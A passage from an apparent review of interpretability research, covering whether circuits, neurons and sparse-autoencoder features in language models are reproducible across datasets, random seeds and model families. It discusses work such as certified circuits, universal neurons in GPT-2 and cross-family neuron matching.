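Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose such a method. They delete each example in the dataset at random with a fixed probability $p$, run an ordinary search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit only if the share of runs that select it exceeds a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.95. If neither inclusion nor exclusion reaches the threshold, the method abstains and leaves the component out. Anani and colleagues prove that, with 99.9% confidence, a decision to include or exclude a component would stay the same after any

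$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, their usual settings for image models, $r$ is only 1. For the task with years in GPT-2 small, they used $\tau = 0.9$ and $p = 0.99$, which gives $r = 50$ for a dataset of 100 prompts. Such heavy deletion leaves one prompt per run on average, so the surviving edges are those that even a prompt or two will nearly always select.

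In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits reached the same accuracy as ordinary ones with 38% to 75% fewer edges, which suggests that an ordinary search includes many unnecessary edges. Anani and colleagues also reran their whole procedure 40 times with different seeds, though only in an image classifier, and found an average overlap of 0.97. Those runs differed only in their random deletions from the same images, so the agreement is high partly because the procedure averages over 1,000 deletions. The guarantee covers changes to the dataset but not to the scoring method or the model, so another scoring method or training run could produce a different circuit.

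### Changing the version of the task

A bootstrap sample contains the same kinds of prompts as the original dataset, but two research groups studying "the same skill" will often write rather different prompts. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter while keeping the rule that determines the answer. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models: GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

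They then tested each circuit on other variants in the same model. Their measure, faithfulness, is 1 if the circuit alone performs as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit. A circuit fails to transfer if it is less faithful to a variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise would explain. Out of 136 pairs of variants, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43, or just under a third:

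| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives an object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which item is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The task with boxes supplies 101 of the pairs, so the total mostly reflects that task. Addition and repeated sequences transferred far better, but this result rests on only 14 pairs. Any shortfall above the noise counts as a failure, so some failures may be slight, though others are not. In Qwen, the circuit for a question about the first box in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant and 0.27 on the variant about the eighth box. The circuits for the first and eighth boxes had a Jaccard index of 0.41, compared with 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions.

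Rai and colleagues also show that a circuit can score well while combining more than one mechanism. In Llama, the addition circuit was useless for the task with boxes (a faithfulness of −0.17), and the boxes circuit was nearly useless for addition (0.12). A search on an equal mixture of both datasets returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both of the separate circuits, and nearly all the others appeared in just one. An ordinary dataset could also combine mechanisms without anyone noticing, and the components found would then depend on the proportions of the mixture.

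If one group uses short sums to find the addition units in Llama and another uses word problems to find them in Qwen, any difference between the units they find may be due to the prompts. The comparison is informative only if both models receive the same prompts, and even then the models may solve different prompts in different ways.

### Dictionaries retrained on the same model

Sparse autoencoders add a further source of variation because their units are themselves learned in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on one fixed language model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the autoencoders' initial weights. They paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They did this once using the directions that activate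 the features and once using the directions that the features write. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

By this rule, dictionaries of about 131,000 features for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. For Pythia 160M, dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear interpretations, so their absence from a dictionary does not mean that the model lacks them.

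How many features reappear across runs depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in other runs. With the popular TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. An older design, which penalizes large activations during training, had 81% stable features and under 1% unstable ones at a similar number of active features, but it reconstructed the model's activations less accurately. Training the TopK autoencoders for longer reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

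These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used larger dictionaries and a stricter matching rule. Both studies still find that a substantial group of features depends on the autoencoder's seed.

One explanation, from Gerasimov and colleagues, is that the model may store several features in a shared plane. Autoencoders with different seeds may then find the same plane but learn different directions within it, because two directions that can describe every point in a plane can still do so after any rotation within it. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known features, 80 with unrelated directions and 20 confined to one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

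In GPT-2 too, the unstable features of one run occupied much the same region of activation space, or subspace, as those of another. Some overlap would be likely anyway, because this subspace is equivalent to about 60% of the available dimensions, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way. The result still matters for comparing dictionaries, because a search for matching features would fail where a comparison of subspaces would show agreement.

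The unstable features also seem to matter less. Removing them did much less damage to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable features, although four times as many were removed to compensate for how seldom they are active. However, damage averaged over ordinary text might not reveal a feature that is important only for a rare skill. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most stable features disappeared, but automatic methods could still write convincing descriptions of the remaining features, so checking reproducibility revealed a problem that the descriptions alone would have hidden.

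### When several sets of neurons do the same job

Even within one trained model, a search for the neurons behind a skill may have more than one good answer. Yavuz (2026) examines this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, a single-author preprint, using two-step questions. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to work out that the character is Simba and then answer "Scar". Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". Yavuz counted the answer as flipped if the model then scored "Simba" above "Scar".

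Twelve neurons have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, few enough to test every one. He did so in three small models and looked for disjoint subsets, meaning subsets with no neuron in common, that could each flip the answer:

| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Median size of the smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions with disjoint subsets that each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
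| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 2 | 7 of 8 |

Replacing 12 random neurons never flipped an answer, so the selected neurons matter. But in 17 of the 28 flipped cases, no single set was necessary. A search that stops at the smallest sufficient set could return completely different neurons on two runs in the same model. Ranking neurons by their individual effects is less prone to this problem because it can include both sets in one list.

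Whether a set looks unique depends partly on how far the model's answer leads the alternative. If "Scar" leads by 3 points and each of six neurons lowers the lead by 2, any two of them will flip the answer, so there are many disjoint pairs. If the lead is 11 points, it takes all six, and the set looks unique although the neurons work exactly as before. Yavuz's results are consistent with this explanation. The effects of his neurons roughly added up, and disjoint subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4 but only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. However, the sample is small, and he chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data. He also identified the disjoint subsets from the model's scores, without checking what text it would generate. Two models could therefore differ in how unique their neuron sets appear just because one model's answers have larger leads.

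### Neurons that recur without carrying the answer

Yavuz's other experiment shows that a search can be highly reproducible and still be misleading. He gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options labelled A and B, and selected 12 neurons largely by how much the model's lead for the right option fell when he set them to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The same neuron was the strongest for all ten questions, and again for all ten when he repeated the search with new questions. Zeroing the original 12 reduced the lead on the new questions by 24%.

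But replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other questions about capitals hardly changed the lead. The activations were nearly constant, typically varying by 0.12 around a magnitude of about 2.5. Zeroing them had removed a constant that the rest of the network relies on, much as zeroing the attention head that always adds 100 to the residual stream would. There was no evidence that the neurons carried any information about Paris or Stockholm.

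Yavuz's experiment rules out question-specific content in the neurons among the questions he tried, but it leaves open their role in the task as a whole. A neuron that is active throughout a task and silent elsewhere would also be constant from question to question, so swapping its values within the task could not reveal its role. Testing whether a neuron is specific to capitals, or to multiple-choice questions, would require swapping in its value from a different task.

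### Within-model agreement as a control

Any report of agreement between two models should also give the agreement between repeated searches within each model. If two dictionaries trained on the same Llama model share 30% of their features, then a 25% match between dictionaries from two different models is close to the highest the method could detect. A reader who saw only the 25% might take it as evidence that the models differ.

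A simple model shows how to combine the two. Suppose that models A and B each have $K$ neurons that matter for a skill, and that a fraction $f$ of them have counterparts that matter in the other model. A search finds each relevant neuron in A with probability $q_A$ and in B with probability $q_B$, and its misses are random. False entries on the lists rarely coincide. Two searches in A will then share $O_{AA} = Kq_A^2$ neurons on average, two searches in B will share $O_{BB} = Kq_B^2$, and a search in A and one in B will share $O_{AB} = fKq_Aq_B$ matched neurons. It follows that

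$$f = \frac{O_{AB}}{\sqrt{O_{AA}\,O_{BB}}}$$

For example, if each list contains 1,000 neurons and repeated searches share 800 in model A and 450 in model B, the denominator is the geometric mean of 800 and 450, which is 600. If the two models' lists then share 300 neurons, the raw overlap is 30%, but about half of the relevant neurons have counterparts in the other model.

The repeated searches should use fresh prompts of the same kind, and both models should receive the same prompts and have lists of the same length. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have an average Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples to be called stable. Their own average was 0.56, well below that threshold.

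The formula fails if the misses are systematic. Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that attribution patching misjudges the same components across prompts, so repeated searches can agree closely on a wrong list. Searches can also agree on neurons that carry nothing relevant to the skill, as the capitals experiment illustrates. Researchers can check for both problems by ablating the selected neurons with values from another task and comparing the damage with that caused by ablating randomly chosen neurons in the same layers.

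## Matching neurons between models that differ only in random seed

Retraining a model from another random seed is the smallest change that produces a new set of neurons. The two models share an architecture and training text, so they should be at least as alike as models of different sizes or families. Gurnee and colleagues therefore studied seeds, hoping to set a rough upper limit on how many neurons could have counterparts after a larger change.

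### How alike retrained models behave

Much of the evidence on behaviour comes from models that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues released with *PolyPythias* (2025). They trained Pythia nine more times at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making ten seeds per size with the original runs. Each run has 154 saved checkpoints. The seed determines both the initial weights and how the training documents are shuffled and packed into sequences, so comparing two runs doesn't separate the effects of the initial weights from those of the data order.

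Models of the same size usually reached similar accuracy across seeds, except for two of the largest, whose training loss had spiked. Answers to individual questions were less consistent between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when their answers are identical. On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5. If both models spread their answers evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 means that they choose the same option 62.5% of the time. Two runs can therefore have the same accuracy but get different questions right.

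Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five of the ten seeds assign to every possible next token. For two models that assign probabilities $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ to each token $s$, their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

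The measured difference between two models is zero if they make identical predictions. Before training, the models are fairly similar because they all give every token about the same probability. They become more alike up to about step 256, as they learn how common each token is. Over the next 2,000 steps or so, they diverge sharply as they begin to use context, although each model's predictions keep improving. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest end training about as far apart as they began.

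After training, the models' predictions are more similar for function words such as "the" and "of" than for nouns and verbs. For rare words, their predictions differ more than they did before training. This suggests that a skill that depends mainly on common grammatical words is more likely to work the same way in two seeds than one that depends on rare words, although the comparison covers only the models' outputs.

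These models are all small. *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a conference abstract by Smith, Reddy and Schwab, describes models with 1.7 billion parameters that differ in initial weights, data order or the subset of data used. Their output distributions also differed but became more similar during training.

### Measuring excess correlation

Neuron matching between retrained networks goes back to *Convergent Learning* (2015), in which Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared networks trained on images. According to Gurnee and colleagues, those networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same individual directions within them. Gurnee and colleagues applied neuron matching to five GPT-2 medium models, labelled a to e, that differed in random seed. They ran the models on 100 million tokens of varied text. For each neuron in model a, they searched every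 layer of each other model for the neuron whose activations had the highest correlation with its own.

Storing the activations of two models over that much text would take 36 petabytes, so the researchers kept only running sums, which were enough to calculate every correlation at the end.

A high correlation is not enough to show a match. Picking the best of 98,304 candidates will produce some fairly high correlations by luck, and a neuron may also correlate with some broad signal that is spread over a whole layer. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a baseline by multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates the layer. The rotated candidates carry the same information as the real neurons, but each is a random mixture of them. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the amount by which its best real match beats its best rotated match, averaged over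 the other models:

$$\varrho_i = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(r_b - \tilde r_b) + (r_c - \tilde r_c) + (r_d - \tilde r_d) + (r_e - \tilde r_e)\big]$$

Here $r_b$ is the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in model b, and $\tilde r_b$ is its highest correlation with any of that model's rotated candidates. The other terms are the same quantities for models c, d and e. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ is above 0.5. The following figures are invented:

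| | Model b | Model c | Model d | Model e | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1, best real match | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Neuron 1, best rotated match | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Neuron 2, best real match | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Neuron 2, best rotated match | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Neuron 1 has an excess correlation of 0.56 and counts as universal. Neuron 2 has close matches in every model too, but random mixtures also match it fairly well, so its excess is only 0.38.

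In the real models, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27%) passed, although the paper reports 1.23%. Neurons that matched well in one seed usually matched well in all of them. For universal neurons, the best of the four correlations exceeded the worst by only 0.105 on average. The closest match also tended to be at a similar depth in the network.

The matches behind these numbers are not one-to-one, because several neurons in model a can match the same neuron in model b. The method also computes correlations over ordinary text, most of which is unrelated to any particular skill. It would therefore miss a match between two neurons that behave alike on sums but differently on everything else. Someone studying arithmetic would also have to compare activations on arithmetic prompts.

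### How the share depends on the model and the threshold

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller GPT-2 and with Pythia-160M, and got very different results:

| Model | Neurons | Share that are universal | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | 4.16% | 1,530 |
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1.27% | 1,253 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | 460 |

They suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow. That would fit the two GPT-2 models, but the share of universal neurons differs threefold between GPT2-small and Pythia-160M, which have the same number of layers and neurons. Those two models differ in training text, in how they represent a token's position, in numerical precision and in whether training randomly dropped some activations. But GPT2-medium matches GPT2-small in all these respects and still has a low share, so neither size nor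 training recipe alone can explain all three figures.

GPT2-small also has more neurons with nearly the same weights as another neuron in the model. If one neuron matches across seeds, its near-duplicates probably will too, which raises the count. The theory of Dravid and colleagues predicts that the number of shared neurons rises with model size, but here it falls by about a fifth from GPT2-small to GPT2-medium. However, duplicates may have inflated the smaller model's count, and Dravid and colleagues count only pairs in which each neuron is the other's closest match.

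The threshold matters a great deal as well. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that 0.5 has no principled basis. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tried three thresholds on five GPT2-small models at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training:

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
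| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At 300,000 steps, the share of universal neurons falls nearly fivefold as the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.6. At that rate, raising excess correlation by about 0.15 across all neurons would triple the share. GPT2-small could therefore have a larger share than the other two models because its neurons match moderately better overall, without having a separate group of shared neurons that the others lack.

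Nandan and colleagues found somewhat higher figures than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found for the same kind of model. Nandan and colleagues used 5 million tokens instead of 100 million, and tested each neuron against one other model at a time instead of averaging over four, which probably lets more neurons pass. Their results still suggest that the high share in GPT2-small is not due to chance in one comparison.

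Most universal neurons appear early in training. The share of neurons that are universal at 100,000 steps is already more than four fifths of the share at 300,000. The study has no earlier checkpoint, so it doesn't show when these neurons first formed. Over 80% of neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. In the last two layers, over 90% stayed universal, while neurons in layers 3 to 5 changed more.

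### What universal neurons do

Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of the universal neurons and then wrote several hundred automatic tests to classify them. Each test takes a property of a token, such as whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of a neuron's variance the property accounts for. They describe several families:

| Family | What the neurons respond to or do |
|---|---|
| Single words | A particular word or part of a word, mostly in the first two layers |
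| Previous token | The token before the current one, such as a comma, mostly in layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | How far into the text the token is, mostly in the first three layers |
| Syntax | Grammatical properties such as negation, plurals and verb forms, at all depths |
| Topic and context | Subjects or kinds of text, such as medicine, places in Canada or text not in English |
| Prediction and suppression | Raise or lower the probability of a related set of next tokens, mostly in later layers |

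The single-word neurons are the most common. They include neurons for individual letters, which respond most strongly to the letter itself and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. Eighteen of the 26 letters had at least one such neuron that passed the threshold.

None of these families corresponds to a skill like arithmetic or logical reasoning. Syntax neurons come closest, since a neuron that responds to plurals could help the model choose between "is" and "are". One prediction neuron raises the probability of numbers from 1700 to 2050, which might help the model complete a span of years. But Gurnee and colleagues did not test how ablating these neurons affects such tasks, and they don't say how many neurons are in each family.

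The families also depend on the tests used, and labels for words and grammar wouldn't reveal a neuron that tracks whether an addition needs a carry. It is therefore unknown how many of the 1,253 neurons matter for a particular skill. If neurons that matter for arithmetic were as likely to be universal as any others, a list of 1,000 such neurons from GPT2-medium would contain about 13 universal ones. The true number could well be higher, since universal neurons tend to have larger weights and may be more important overall.

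Some roles shared across seeds would affect nearly every skill. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium that writes a large vector to the residual stream in a direction that barely favours any token over another. The final normalization step rescales the whole residual stream, so adding this vector shrinks everything else in it and makes the model less certain. When the researchers raised the neuron's activation, the model's predictions became more spread out, but the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They also found neurons that can nearly turn off an attention head by making it attend to the first token in the text, from which it usually copies very little. Neurons like these could appear on the lists for many tasks in every seed without being specific to any one task.

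The prediction and suppression neurons also show that models can share a pattern without having matched neurons. Gurnee and colleagues used the weights alone to calculate which tokens each neuron favours or suppresses. In all five seeds of GPT2-medium, prediction neurons become more common after about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons take over near the end. Five Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, show largely the same progression. The calculation does not match neurons between models, and nearly 99% of the neurons in GPT2-medium fail the test for a universal counterpart.

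The activity of universal neurons suggests that they tend to respond to a single feature. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) tests this more directly by scoring how selective each neuron is. More selective neurons had closer matches in other models, but this link was weaker among language models than among image models. The language models were GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama, which differ in much more than their seeds.

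### What happens when researchers ablate universal neurons

Nandan and colleagues ablated universal neurons by setting their outputs to zero, then measured how much the model's predictions changed. Ablating all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially and made them worse, while ablating the non-universal neurons had little effect. When they ablated one layer at a time, the universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect.

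The size of this difference is hard to judge. Nandan and colleagues say that they ablated "all non-universal neurons" as a control, which would be about 94% of the neurons in the model. It is hard to believe that ablating so many would leave a language model almost unaffected. If they used a smaller sample, the comparison depends on its size, which they do not state.

Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights than others in the same layer, so removing one usually removes more of the layer's output. A fairer control would use non-universal neurons with weights of similar size. Replacing activations with zero can also remove a constant that later layers rely on, as in Yavuz's experiment with capital cities. Nandan and colleagues did not report results from replacing activations with their mean or with values from other inputs.

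The large effect in the first layer makes sense if many of its universal neurons identify the current word, because nearly everything the model does later depends on that. But these neurons would then be important for all skills. The experiment measures general prediction, so it gives no evidence that removing a universal neuron harms one skill more than another.

### Comparing features instead of neurons

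If features are spread over neurons in superposition, models trained from two seeds could share features without having matching neurons. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for shared features in nine Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds. McCann, an independent researcher, also described the work in a forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*.

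McCann trained an autoencoder on each model's residual stream and compared the directions that the autoencoders' features write. In the middle layers, at least 99% of features had a counterpart in a model with another seed with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best matches had an average similarity of 0.91 to 0.93.

But an autoencoder trained on one seed's activations usually failed when McCann applied it to another seed's. McCann measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. The mean score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and was negative from the third layer onwards. After McCann applied the single rotation that best aligned the two models' activations, the same autoencoder scored between 0.85 and 0.99.

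The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. A standard measure of how far a rotation is from no rotation averages about $\sqrt{2d}$ for random rotations in $d$ dimensions. For Pythia-70M's 512-dimensional residual stream, this is 32.00, and McCann's average was 31.99. This is consistent with the residual stream being free to rotate, which MLP neurons are not.

The post's title overstates how well the features match. One of McCann's controls shows that reconstruction is a weak test of whether two models share features. In a much smaller transformer trained to match brackets, the autoencoder scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. So a good score after rotation may only mean that the two models' activations have a similar overall spread.

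A better test is whether a feature is active on the same text in both models. Before rotation, at most 8% of features in any layer correlated above 0.5 with themselves across seeds. After rotation, between 15% and 51% did, depending on the layer. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders retrained on the same model learn different features. This test avoids that problem by applying one autoencoder to both models.

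The high similarity between the features' directions is also hard to reconcile with a random rotation. If one model's features were randomly rotated relative to the other's, the best match among about 4,000 directions in 512 dimensions should have a cosine similarity below 0.2. McCann trained the autoencoders on only 65,536 tokens, so if they started from the same initial weights, they may have stayed close to them. That would make their features look alike whatever the models had learned. A replication with longer training and different initial weights for each autoencoder could test this.

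McCann also tested whether steering vectors, which are directions added to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, transfer between seeds. McCann built three vectors for one Pythia seed, including one for positive and negative sentiment, and added them unchanged to the other seeds. They disturbed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. McCann predicts that rotating the vectors first would fix this, but did not test it.

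### The missing test of skill neurons

These studies start from all the neurons or features in a model and look for counterparts in another model. To find out whether a skill's neurons recur across seeds, researchers would need to start from the skill. They could locate the neurons for verb agreement in one seed, find the closest match for each in a second seed, and ablate those matches. If the second model then lost verb agreement but kept its other abilities, the matched neurons would have the same causal role as the originals. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind on transformers pretrained from different seeds.

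The closest precedent is much older. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, trained 18 recurrent networks, an earlier type of language model. Fifteen translated English into one of five languages, with three networks per language, and three simply copied English. The networks for each language saw different parts of the training data, so they differed in more than their seeds. The "neurons" were coordinates of a 500-dimensional hidden state. Bau and colleagues ranked them by their highest correlation, positive or negative, with any neuron in the other networks:

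$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\;m' \neq m}\left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|$$

In an English–Spanish network, zeroing the top 50 neurons lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 or 3. Many of the top neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence, like some of the universal neurons in GPT-2.

Bau and colleagues also followed one neuron in an English–Arabic network that distinguished present from past tense. Its closest matches in the other two English–Arabic networks had correlations of 0.66 and 0.57 with it. The matches were weaker in the networks for Chinese, which does not mark tense on verbs, and weaker still in two of the three copying networks. In the translation networks, all the matched neurons were among the five best predictors of tense. Counting the original, 9 of the 15 were the single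 best predictor. Bau and colleagues could also change the tense of some translations by altering individual neurons. These results make it plausible that a skill neuron can have counterparts with the same role, but the erasure experiment did not test this directly, because it chose neurons by correlation and measured overall translation quality.

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) compared two ways of choosing neurons in translation networks. Erasing the neurons that correlated most across models did more damage than erasing those that best predicted linguistic properties. The neurons that recur most reliably may therefore be ones that the whole model depends on, while neurons for a particular skill may recur less often.

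A more recent experiment does start from a task and intervene on its neurons, but it uses only one pretrained model. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) uses adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of an existing model. Neurons found with one adapter for an addition task could still steer the model's behaviour after the researchers retrained the adapter from another seed, while randomly chosen neurons could not. Like the skill neurons Wang and colleagues found in RoBERTa, these neurons were mostly in the original model, which did not change.

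Researchers could run the missing experiment on the PolyPythias models with little effort. They could separately ablate the matched neurons, the second model's own verb-agreement neurons, and random neurons in the same layers, then compare the effects. The choice of skills would be limited, though, because both models must have a skill before researchers can look for its neurons. Even the largest PolyPythias model does no better than chance on several of the benchmarks that van der Wal and colleagues used.

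## Matching neurons across model sizes and families

Comparing individual neurons is harder across model families than between two copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds, because models from different families can differ in tokenizer, layers and training text. Dravid and colleagues made the largest such comparison across families. Their capacity-allocation model predicts that larger models share a larger number of neurons but a smaller fraction of their total. They tested this prediction on four families of language models, with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters.

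### Rosetta neurons in image models

The method comes from vision research. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) compared eight networks, including image classifiers, networks trained without labels, and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images. The researchers generated 1,600 images with a GAN and ran the other networks on them. They then correlated each unit in the GAN with each unit in the other networks, over all the images and all positions in them. Two units matched if each was among the five units most correlated with the other. The researchers called the matching units Rosetta neurons, after the Rosetta Stone, which carries one text in three scripts.

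Some of the matched units responded almost identically, so the researchers grouped them into concepts. A dataset typically yielded about 50 concepts, such as outlines, noses and the colour red. The researchers also used the matches to transfer information between networks. They recorded how the matched units of a recognition network responded to a picture of a dog, then adjusted the input of a GAN trained on cats until its matched units responded similarly. The GAN produced a cat in the dog's pose.

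### Comparing models that split text differently

Image models can be compared position by position, but language models from different families often split the same text into different tokens. Dravid and colleagues keep only the token boundaries that both models share, then average each neuron's activations over the tokens between those boundaries. Suppose model A splits "JavaScript code" into "Java", "Script" and " code", while model B splits it into "JavaScript" and " code". The only boundary they share inside the text is the one before " code". If a neuron in model A has an activation of 0.2 on "Java" and 0.8 on "Script", its value for the whole word is 0.5, which can be compared with a neuron's activation on "JavaScript" in model B. Averaging may hide some matches between neurons that respond to parts of words.

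The similarity of neuron $u$ in one model and neuron $v$ in the other is their Pearson correlation over all $T$ shared spans:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{a_u(t)-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{a_v(t)-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

Here $a_u(t)$ is the neuron's activation on span $t$, and $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are its mean and standard deviation. Dravid and colleagues calculated this for every pair of neurons, regardless of layer, using about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text dataset.

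They then applied a stricter rule than the one for image models: two neurons match only if each is the other's single most correlated partner. The following correlations are invented:

| | Neuron B1 | Neuron B2 | Neuron B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A1 | **0.80** | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Neuron A2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Neuron A3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | **0.20** |

A1 and B1 match, and so do A3 and B3, although their correlation is only 0.20. A2 has no partner, even though its correlation with B1 is 0.60, because B1 correlates more strongly with A1. The rule has no minimum correlation, so its counts are not comparable with the shares of universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found with a threshold of 0.5. It also allows each neuron only one partner, so if a larger model splits one neuron's function across several neurons, at most one of them can match.

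A matching rule with no minimum correlation could admit many pairs that match by chance. If two models had $N$ neurons each and all correlations were independent random numbers, each of the $N^2$ pairs would have a $1/(2N-1)$ chance of being the highest in both its row and its column of the correlation matrix, giving about $N/2$ matches by chance. Dravid and colleagues measured the number of chance matches by shuffling the text positions of one model, so that each neuron kept its usual range of activations but the two models no longer saw the same text. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and the number did not grow steadily with model size. Chance correlations are evidently far from independent, perhaps because a few neurons with rare, extreme activations account for most of the highest ones. Networks with random weights also produced few matches, with no upward trend as model size increased.

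These controls show that the matches depend on training and on shared responses to the text. They don't show how many of the weaker matches come from signals spread over a whole layer, because Dravid and colleagues did not include the kind of rotated baseline that Gurnee and colleagues used.

### How the number of matches grows

Dravid and colleagues compared Pythia and GPT-2 with OPT, a family from Meta, and Qwen2.5, a family from Alibaba. They used only pretrained models, without the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant, and always paired models of about the same size:

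| Families | Comparisons | Smallest models | Largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia and GPT-2 | 3 | 160M and 124M | 1.4B and 1.5B |
| Pythia and OPT | 6 | 160M and 125M | 12B and 13B |
| OPT and Qwen2.5 | 5 | 1.3B and 1.5B | 30B and 32B |
| OPT, Pythia and GPT-2 | 3 | 125M, 160M and 124M | 1.3B, 1.4B and 1.5B |
| Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 | 4 | 1.4B, 1.3B and 1.5B | 12B, 13B and 14B |

For each row, they fitted a power law to the number of matches $R$:

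$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

where $x$ is the average number of neurons in the models. The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 in every case. An exponent of 1 would mean that the number of matches grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Dravid and colleagues show the counts themselves only in graphs, so the exponents are the most precise figures they give.

The models range from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a 50-fold increase. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of matches grows by a factor of $50^{0.6} \approx 10.5$, and the share of neurons with a match falls to $10.5/50$, or about a fifth of what it was. If 1,000 of 40,000 neurons had matches in the smaller models (an invented number), about 10,500 of 2 million would have them in the larger ones, and the share would fall from 2.5% to 0.5%. The exact exponent makes a considerable difference:

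| Exponent | Growth in matches | Share of neurons matched, relative to the smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 times | 14% |
| 0.6 | 10.5 times | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15.5 times | 31% |

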